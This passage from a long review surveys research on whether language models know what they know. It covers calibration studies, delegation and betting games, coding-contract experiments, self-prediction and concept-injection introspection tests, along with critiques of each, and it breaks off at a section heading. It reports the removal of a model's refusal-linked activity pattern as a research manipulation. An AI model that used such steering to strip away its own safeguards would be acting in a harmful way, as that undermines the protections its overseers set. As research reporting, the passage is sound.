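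After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model separated new trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an area under the curve of 0.86. The area was higher for arithmetic, at 0.93, but only slightly better than chance for guessing the last word of a passage, at 0.61. Training on that task too raised its area to 0.85. The predictions also changed sensibly with new information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when it was also given a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

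These results left open what the models had learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated this with ten small open models. They used multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without reasoning first. For each question, they compared the model's prediction with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how strongly it favoured any one option:

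*consistency = 1 − H / log M*

*H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and *M* is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all its probability on one option, even if that option is wrong. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

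Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of .04. Yax and colleagues then trained a copy of each model to predict the original's accuracy, and they read the predictions directly from the copy's internal activity. On topics left out of training, the correlation rose to .73. Some of that gain could come from using internal activity instead of stated confidence.

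The results behind the .73 differ between arithmetic and medicine. The arithmetic training questions included easy addition and harder multiplication, and the test questions were easy multiplication. On this test, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated with its accuracy at .99. In medicine, where the test covered new topics such as ophthalmology, its predictions correlated with its accuracy at .81 and with its consistency at .94. When the model reliably chose the same wrong answer, it usually predicted that it would be right.

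The arithmetic result did not carry over to other subjects. Models that had learned to predict their accuracy on arithmetic gave predictions that tracked their consistency instead on questions about science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the prediction matched consistency rather than accuracy. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training than accuracy tracking, which was limited to questions similar to those the models had trained on.

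Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge. A model can learn from its results on many similar questions that it is good at subtraction and bad at long multiplication, as a teacher could by marking its work. They compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the model draws on how consistently it gives the same answer. The consistency signal was already present halfway through the network, so it was not merely a copy of the final output.

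### What a high score says about self-knowledge

If a model's confidence tracks its consistency, its Type 2 score will depend heavily on the questions. Suppose a model takes two sets of 100 questions, answers 80 in each consistently, and is confident on exactly those 80. On ordinary trivia, 76 of the 80 consistent answers and 8 of the other 20 are right, so the area under the Type 2 ROC curve is 0.83. On questions about popular misconceptions, only 48 of the 80 and 8 of the other 20 are right, and the area falls to 0.56, even though the model's confidence tracks its consistency equally well on both sets.

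A high score therefore shows that a model's confidence predicted its errors well on a particular set of questions, but not that the model can recognise when it is wrong. The medical chatbot described at the start would refer its low-confidence answers to a clinician but not any false belief it held with high confidence, and those may be the most dangerous errors.

People may be similar in this respect. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their own consistency more closely than their accuracy. Nobody can compare a belief directly with the truth, so the best available clue to its accuracy may be how settled it is. On this view, consistency tracking is a real but limited form of monitoring.

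It is also unclear how far the result applies to the confidence that larger models state in words. Meyer and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.96 and 0.94 for the two models, against 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. This suggests stated confidence can reflect more than consistency. But they used only three extra answers per question, a crude measure of consistency, and the two models made only nine and eight errors. All the repeated answers supported the mistake in four of the nine errors and two of the eight.

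As with self-rankings, a stricter test of self-knowledge is whether another model can predict a model's errors equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.35% when trained to predict whether it would answer questions correctly, and that Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.0% when trained to make the same predictions about Llama. A different model could evidently learn most of what Llama had learned about its own errors.

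Kadavath and colleagues had looked for a difference of this kind between two models of equal size trained on different text, and found a small one. The first model gave itself an average 46% chance of answering correctly on questions that only it could answer, and 41% on questions that only the second could answer. The second model showed a similar gap in its own favour. But when both models were trained to predict the first model's results, the first had no advantage, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.863 for each. The second model did better at predicting its own results, at 0.872 against 0.846. If these models had any privileged knowledge of what they knew, it added little to what another model could learn from their results.

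## Tests in which the model must act on its self-knowledge

Animals cannot rate their confidence, so psychologists test them for metacognition by watching what they do when unsure. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes one experiment with rodents. The animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It can then wait for a reward, which comes after a variable delay, or give up and start a new trial. If it waits more often after correct choices than after incorrect ones, it must have some information about whether it chose correctly. In other experiments, the animal can decline a trial.

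In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted this approach to language models. Ackerman argues that models learn from so much introspective writing that they can produce a convincing account of their own thoughts from memory. Ackerman therefore ignored what models said about themselves and designed two games that a model could win only by acting on self-knowledge.

### The Delegate Game

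Ackerman first gave 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, a baseline test of several hundred questions and recorded which ones each model got right. The questions came from GPQA and from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Each set had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

In the game, the model first sees how a simulated teammate did on 50 other questions. For each new question, it either answers or passes the question to the teammate, and its goal is to get the team as many right answers as possible.

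Suppose the model gets 50% of the questions right and the teammate gets 40%. A model with no self-knowledge does best by answering everything, for a team score of 50%. A model with perfect self-knowledge answers only the half it would get right and passes the rest to the teammate. If the teammate gets 40% of those right, the team scores 70%.

Most teams did clearly worse than their better member would have done alone. Only those with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

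A poor team score can have causes other than poor self-knowledge. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering. Ackerman therefore mainly used the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had got the question right at baseline. With controls for how hard the questions looked, the highest correlation for any model on any question set was .3. If a model could get half the questions right and delegated half, a correlation of .3 without those controls would mean that it answered 65% of the questions it could get right and 35% of those it couldn't. Newer models tended to do better, but few showed the correlation on all four question sets.

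The correlation still partly depends on how reluctant a model is to delegate. If a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong and delegates only ten, all from those 50, its correlation is just .33. GPT-5's weak result may partly reflect this reluctance.

Baseline correctness is also only a rough guide to the uncertainty a model could have detected, because a model can be confidently wrong. For models whose output probabilities were available, Ackerman used a second measure, the entropy (spread) of the probabilities over the answer options at baseline. Entropy's correlation with delegation reached almost .5 for the best model. In Yax and colleagues' terms, these models were acting on how settled their answers were, which is different from knowing whether the answers were right.

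Part of this correlation could arise without any monitoring, because "delegate" is a fifth option alongside the four answers in the multiple-choice game. Suppose "delegate" always has a probability of 30%. If the model gives 55% to one answer, it picks that answer. If it spreads the remaining 70% evenly, each answer has only 17.5%, so it delegates. To test this explanation, Ackerman had some models output only their decision to answer or delegate, then showed them the question again if they chose to answer. The correlations shrank but generally did not disappear.

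The models' explanations for their choices were less reliable than the choices themselves. At different times, Claude Opus 4.1 put its score on the practice questions at 22%, 64% and 36%, although it had no feedback on its answers.

### Questions that look hard to anyone

A more serious problem is that some questions look hard to anyone. One question in SimpleQA asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Someone who had never used a particular model could guess that it would get this wrong. A model that delegates such questions helps its team, but it may be relying on general knowledge about which questions are hard. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* makes the same point about confidence ratings.

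Ackerman controlled for each question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, as well as for human difficulty ratings on GPQA and the type of answer required on SimpleQA. For models whose probabilities are available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of the percentage of college-educated people who would answer correctly.

A partial correlation then estimates how closely correctness and the decision to answer are related among questions that look equally easy. With a single control, the formula is

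*partial correlation = (r(CA) − r(CE) × r(AE)) / √((1 − r(CE)²) × (1 − r(AE)²))*

where *C* is correctness at baseline, *A* is the choice to answer, *E* is how easy the question looks, and *r* is the correlation between two of them.

The controls do not seem sufficient to isolate self-knowledge. Suppose a model has none, and that correctness and the choice to answer each correlate .55 with how easy the question is for language models in general. The two then correlate .30. Controlling for a perfect measure of easiness would reduce this correlation to zero. But if the available measure correlates only .7 with true easiness, it correlates .385 with both correctness and the choice to answer, and a partial correlation of .18 remains, which is well within the range of Ackerman's results.

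Ackerman's measures of easiness are probably imperfect, because they mostly measure how hard questions are for people. Language models have difficulties of their own, many of which they share with each other. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of small models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A better control would be how often other models get each question right, which Ackerman's baseline tests could supply.

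In a stricter test, Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained other classifiers to make the same predictions from a different model's activity. Over the full set of questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. On questions that only one of the two models got right, it gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths. *Generalized Correctness Models*, which did not separate out such questions, found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across five model families.

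Models may have some information about their own factual knowledge that an outside observer lacks, but apparently not much. Ackerman's correlations could come from that information, from the questions' general difficulty, or from both. Ackerman acknowledges that unknown confounds may remain and that training may have taught some models which kinds of questions they answer poorly.

The games reduce the problem. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings usually followed the surface cues more closely than their delegation did, and followed entropy less closely. But even in the game, the cues often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did, and sometimes misled the models. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at answering them.

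### The Second Chance Game

The second game tests whether a model can work out which answer it would give. The tester repeats a question from the baseline test without showing the model its earlier answer, says that answer was wrong even if it was right, and asks for a different one. A model with perfect self-knowledge would work out its earlier answer and always choose another.

Models sometimes change their answers simply because the prompt has changed. To measure this, Ackerman also told them that their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. The score is

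*normalised lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)*

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game, its lift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Perfect self-knowledge would give a lift of 1. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

A high lift alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model that picks one of four options at random changes its answer 75% of the time. With a neutral rate of 20%, its lift would be 0.69, higher than that of any model in the study. Ackerman therefore checked for three strategies that need no self-knowledge: choosing at random, choosing an implausible option and adding noise. Of the 12 model configurations that allowed these checks, only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of the strategies could explain.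 In an interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, GPT-4o switched to its second most likely baseline answer in 73% of its changes on factual questions, compared with the 33% expected from random switching.

These checks do not exclude a simpler explanation, that the model avoids the most tempting option and picks the next best without working out its own earlier answer. A sensible person would do the same if a teacher said that another student got the question wrong. Telling the model that a different model had answered wrongly would test this, because a model that uses self-knowledge should respond differently when the wrong answer was its own.

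Models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure of them. This is surprising because a model should find its earlier answer easiest to predict, and so to avoid, when it was sure of it. A confident model may keep its answer because it gives little weight to the claim that it was wrong. In that case, a low lift would not show a lack of self-knowledge either.

### Coding contracts with a penalty for failure

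The two games use short questions, but many people now give models longer tasks, where wrongly deciding to go ahead can have serious consequences. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on programming tasks with Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the first experiment, researchers asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before it tried any of them. They switched hidden reasoning off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). More capable Claude models did better on both counts, but the Llama and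 GPT models showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, the model played a contractor who received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for working code and costing $1 for a failure. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, with its earlier jobs and their results still in the conversation. Barkan and colleagues chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. Accepting every job or declining every job would therefore break even on average. A model with perfect self-knowledge would accept only the jobs it could do and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

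GPT-4.1 accepted about as many jobs at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, accepting about half the offers from the fifth onwards, and made more money, but it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. Its estimates of its chances of success fell only a little, but because it had a high standard for accepting jobs, this was enough to make it decline many more. Profit alone would have given the false impression that its self-knowledge had improved.

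These contracts do not control for the surface-difficulty confound. Barkan and colleagues drew the jobs from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so a model could earn the maximum by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general.

The third experiment tested ten models on 499 longer software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After each step, such as opening a file or running a test, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Only four models were significantly better at telling success from failure after they had finished than after their first step, even though they had more information by then. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve. Models with reasoning switched on did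 no better than the others.

### Bad estimates and bad decisions

Barkan and colleagues also report that all the models made roughly rational decisions, given their own estimates. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, its expected earnings are 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1, or 60 cents, so it should accept. But if its real chance is 50%, it will only break even on average. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is a failure of monitoring rather than control. To decide better, the model needs more accurate estimates or a rule that corrects for their bias, not training in how to weigh gains and losses.

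"Rational" has a limited meaning here. The researchers looked for a cut-off such that the model accepted jobs above it and declined those below it, with a separate cut-off for each level of profit so far. Nearly all decisions fit. They then worked out how much the model valued money from the fact that it should be indifferent at the cut-off:

*p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)*

Here *p* is the cut-off, *w* is the profit so far in dollars, and *u* is the value the model places on it. The formula guarantees that *u* rises with profit, because it implies that each dollar is worth (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as the one before, which is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1. With a cut-off of 70%, for example, the next dollar is worth 43% as much as the last, so the model is cautious but still prefers more money. They counted the rise in *u* as evidence of rationality, but the evidence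 is that the models applied fairly consistent cut-offs.

The format might partly explain even that consistency, because the models gave the estimate and the decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "90%" is likely to follow it with "yes". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* partly addresses this concern by collecting confidence ratings before offering the choice to withhold the answer. The ratings still predicted that choice, and they predicted it better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

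*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly the opposite failure in GPT-4o. The model got 63.7% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right when it had to answer, and its output probabilities were a good guide to its errors, with an AUROC of 0.90. When it could decline, perfect self-knowledge would have led it to decline about 36% of the questions and get the rest right. It declined 57%, and its accuracy on the others rose only to 69%. If it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest probabilities, it would have got roughly nine in ten right. GPT-4o therefore made poor use of the information in its probabilities, perhaps partly because the prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

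Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence causes a model to answer. They recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to declining, and on questions where it barely did. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two as the model processed new questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they subtracted the most and 7% when they added the most, which shows that this difference in activity affects the decision. However, they had defined confidence partly by how little the model favoured declining, so they may have been adjusting its inclination to decline as well as its confidence.

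### Results for newer models

Newer models have since replaced those in Ackerman's games and Barkan's contracts, but at least one later generation was still overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. A fresh copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after seeing the finished code.

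| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were somewhat better at telling success from failure before they saw the code than afterward. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code made the reviewing copy more confident. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for working and broken code by about the same amount, so they were no better at distinguishing the two.

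A model's doubt can also be uninformative. When a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 judged work in progress, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The estimate fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed.

For models from the second half of 2026, the closest equivalent to the opt-out tests used with animals is *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis (2025). A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining earns none. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

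Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, so an index of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong and declined 9%. It would have scored 67 if it had declined every question it couldn't answer, and 34 if it had answered all of those questions wrong. Declining therefore gained it about 9 of a possible 33 points. Some of its wrong answers may have been reasonable guesses, since under these rules answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

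A willingness to decline is not enough to show self-knowledge either. The tiny MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 1%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. MiniCPM5-1B presumably declines almost every question it can't answer correctly, but a model could also do that by declining nearly every question, including ones it could answer.

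*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested control in newer models without requiring self-knowledge. In 324 scenarios, a model made three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompt gave the costs and the rules for the partner's performance, so the researchers could calculate the best choice each time. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios, GPT-6 Luna in 75% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62%.

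A common mistake was to buy tests that were not worth their price. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where it should not have. Models made consistent decisions on Barkan's contracts, but those required only a yes or no to each offer, so this consistency may not carry over to longer plans. Some current models would make poor decisions in such plans even with accurate estimates.

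## Tests of introspection: self-prediction and injected concepts

A model that hands hard questions to a teammate may only be judging their difficulty as a well-informed outsider would. A test of privileged access therefore needs to use facts about the model that outsiders cannot easily guess, and to compare the model's answers with those of an outsider that has tried to learn these facts.

### Predicting one's own answers

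Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict small properties of answers they had not yet given. For example, one question asked for the second character of the model's output if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether the model would give an even or an odd number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers found the right answers by giving the original prompt to the same model in a separate conversation. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

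Before training, the models did little better than they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The examples would teach any model a lot about GPT-4o, so this rise does not show privileged access. To test for it, the researchers trained other models on the same number of examples of GPT-4o's behaviour, then repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B as the model being predicted. If the examples were the only source of information, no model should have had a consistent advantage in predicting itself.

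| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself best, so general ability cannot explain the result. GPT-4o was the stronger model, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples did not close the gap. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

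Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its predictions about itself should change. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The model was therefore not just repeating what it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

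These advantages of 13 to 17 points are much larger than those Kadavath and colleagues found when models predicted whether they would answer correctly. One likely reason is that models tend to find the same questions hard, while the second letter of a completion is an arbitrary detail that varies between models.

### Simulation and stored facts

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its own answer by simulating itself. The question contains the whole original prompt, so the network can work out "Fuji" much as it normally would and then pick out the "u", just as a person can find out whether they would laugh at a joke by hearing it. Simulation gives the model access to its own behavior that an outsider lacks, but it requires no description of the model's own thinking.

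Simulation would also explain why the ability is narrow. Trained models could not predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also did not consistently improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge.

*Looking Inward* did not rule out another explanation for its result, which is that two models with different training data may also differ in how easily they learn to predict a given model, even if neither introspects. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for how similar two models' internal predictions were, used no extra training, and found that models failed to introspect. The result in *Looking Inward* is therefore evidence that training can produce this ability, not that models have it by default.

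In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) regard an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result of this kind. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each assigned random weights for five attributes of an item such as a flat or a refrigerator. The weights never appeared in the training data. When the researchers asked GPT-4o how heavily it weighted each attribute, its answers correlated at .54 with the weights implied by its choices. The model could not have guessed random weights from common sense, or inferred them from its earlier choices, which were not in the same conversation. But training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which it later retrieved without observing its decisions as it made them.

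### Adding a concept to a model's activity

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, tested whether a model can report its current internal state. Such reports are hard to check because researchers rarely know the right answer. Lindsey solved this by injecting a known concept into the model.

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Lindsey recorded these numbers at one layer after the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted their average for the same request about other words. This leaves a pattern that stands for bread:

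*concept vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words*

To inject the concept, Lindsey added this pattern while the model processed a prompt that had nothing to do with bread:

*new activations = normal activations + strength × concept vector*

Injecting the concept of bread doesn't change the prompt, so a model that correctly reports bread cannot have read about it there. Passing the test therefore requires privileged access to the model's internal state.

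In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it, and that some trials contain an injection while others are controls. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Without control trials, a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every injection. In 100 control trials, the standard Claude models never reported an injected thought.

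Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a hit if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before naming the concept. The last requirement excludes replies in which the injection causes the model to write the word, and the model then infers from the out-of-place word that something was injected. This happened when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters". The model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injection.

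Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 scored hits in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The models usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed them. In one case, a model injected with "dust" described a speck of dust as if it could see it. Sometimes the concept affected the wording of a denial, as when a model reported no injected thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

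Lindsey also tested several simpler explanations. The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions it normally answered with no, as a general bias towards yes would have. To test whether the model claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about an injected concept such as bread, Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still scored hits in 18% of 50 trials. Random patterns, even at much greater strength, led to reports of an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

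The results depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies to injections suggested introspection.

In another experiment, the prompt did not mention injections. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. That answer was wrong, but it apparently depended on a record of the model's earlier activity as well as on the text.

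### Replications in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject concepts into Claude because the company does not release its weights, so most follow-up studies use open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, found that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B detected some injections without false alarms under several wordings of the prompt.

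Gemma's tendency to refuse requests seemed to hide part of its ability to detect injected concepts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity linked to refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which Gemma also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Some or all of this improvement may reflect a greater general tendency to answer yes. In signal detection terms, 63.8% hits and 7.3% false alarms give a *d′* of about 1.8. The original 10.8% of hits would give the same *d′* if the false-alarm rate had been about 0.1%, which could easily go undetected in a modest number of control trials. A greater tendency to answer yes does not explain another result in the same paper, in which a single trained adjustment to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without raising false alarms.

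Macar and colleagues traced detection to two groups of features, which are recurring patterns in the network's activity. Features soon after the injected layer respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise lead the model to answer no. Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of exactly opposite pairs built from concepts it usually detected. This could not happen if injections merely pushed the model along a single "yes" direction.

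The ability to tell injected trials from controls appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

Smaller models can fail for another reason. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to answer yes to factual questions whose correct answer was no. This shift correlated at .999 with the shift on the question about injected thoughts. Lindsey's control showed no such effect in Claude, so researchers need to repeat the check for each model.

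Asking where the injection occurred avoids this bias towards yes. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) marked ten words in a prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none", so the researchers didn't need another model to grade the answers. Gemma 3 12B chose the right position in 66% of injected trials, Qwen3 4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 44%, compared with 10% for random guessing. These figures come from concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. Llama also gave many false alarms, answering "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection when the labels were shuffled digits.

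Zou and colleagues found that one group of components mainly controlled whether a model reported a position, while another mainly controlled which position it named. They combined the first group's activity from an injection at one word with the second group's activity from an injection at a different word. The models named the word used for the second group in 38% to 40% of trials and the word used for the first group in 3% to 5%.

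Training can sharply improve detection of injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that detected only 1.2% of injections and trained it to detect them reliably. Singh and colleagues cite a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 95.5% with no false alarms. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect every injection and name 84% of the concepts. But training the model to detect injections helped it only to a limited extent in naming the concepts, and neither detection nor naming training helped much with controlling concepts. The model had apparently learned a specific task rather than a general ability to monitor itself.

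### Two conditions for a test of introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that a high score on a test is evidence of introspection in a strong sense only if the test meets two conditions. It must require privileged access, so that nobody can solve it from the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

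Privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model that judges a film review to be positive bases that judgement on its activations, but this would not count as introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect injections accurately without representing anything about the model's thinking.

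Researchers have applied the privileged-access condition to studies in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model reads sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label based on the model's internal response to that sentence. It then predicts the labels of new sentences. Correct predictions may not show that the model has access to its internal activity, because the labels may simply follow the meaning of the text.

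To test this, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them in context. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The researchers also made new labels that were still based on the model's activations but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning. With these labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

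They obtained a similar result for a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model predicts how strongly it holds a fact it knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicts that fact. Gemma 3 27B predicted which of three strength labels applied with 48% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only the names involved reached 57%. The labels were therefore largely predictable from the names, so a correct prediction is not evidence of privileged access. The comparison does not show that Gemma could have learned the same shortcut, because the classifier learned from 450 examples and Gemma from only 30.

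### Injection or prompt manipulation

Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition, so Singh and colleagues asked what the models were detecting. In Lindsey's design, the injected trials are the only unusual ones, so a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd, without detecting any interference with its activations.

Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection in 10.9% of injected trials, none of the controls and 48.5% of the trials with the manipulated prompt. But neither answer fit the manipulated trials, because the prompt had pushed the concept on the model without an injection.

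The researchers then offered a third answer, for prompt manipulation. Under one wording, Llama 3.1 70B responded as follows:

| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injection | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama often detected injections but attributed them to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. When it reported something unusual, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. This difference is weak evidence that Llama can tell the two apart, because results varied widely between concepts.

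The manipulation was in plain text, so a model could recognise it by reading the prompt carefully. Llama's failure may therefore partly reflect poor understanding of the task, and a newer model could pass the test without introspecting. Singh and colleagues accept that passing would not establish second-order computation. They also could not test the Claude models on which Lindsey's claims mainly rest.

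Lindsey had already acknowledged that the paper did not directly show that the model represents its own state, and that the mechanism might be shallow. The dispute is therefore partly about how much the phrase "introspective awareness" implies.

Zou and colleagues, whose work the critique did not target, dispute the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective if the model's report depends on that change, does not rely on the model's earlier output and does not directly translate the change into words. Their separate components for whether and where to report a change make a direct translation less likely, but these components do not show that the model represents the change as a fact about itself.

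In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the activations where the model would give its answer. The classifier was right 99.1% of the time, and 37% of the time even in an untrained network, compared with 11% by chance. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model that reports it may have very little access to the rest of its processing.

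There is evidence that, after training, some models can predict their own short answers better than other models can predict them, and that some can report a change in their activations that cannot be inferred from the text. The evidence does not yet show that they recognise the change as interference or monitor their own thinking in ordinary use. The studies based on predicting labels provide no good evidence of privileged access. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated injection experiments on a wide range of models, called the results "fairly messy", and concluded that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection.

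### Hit rates as a ranking

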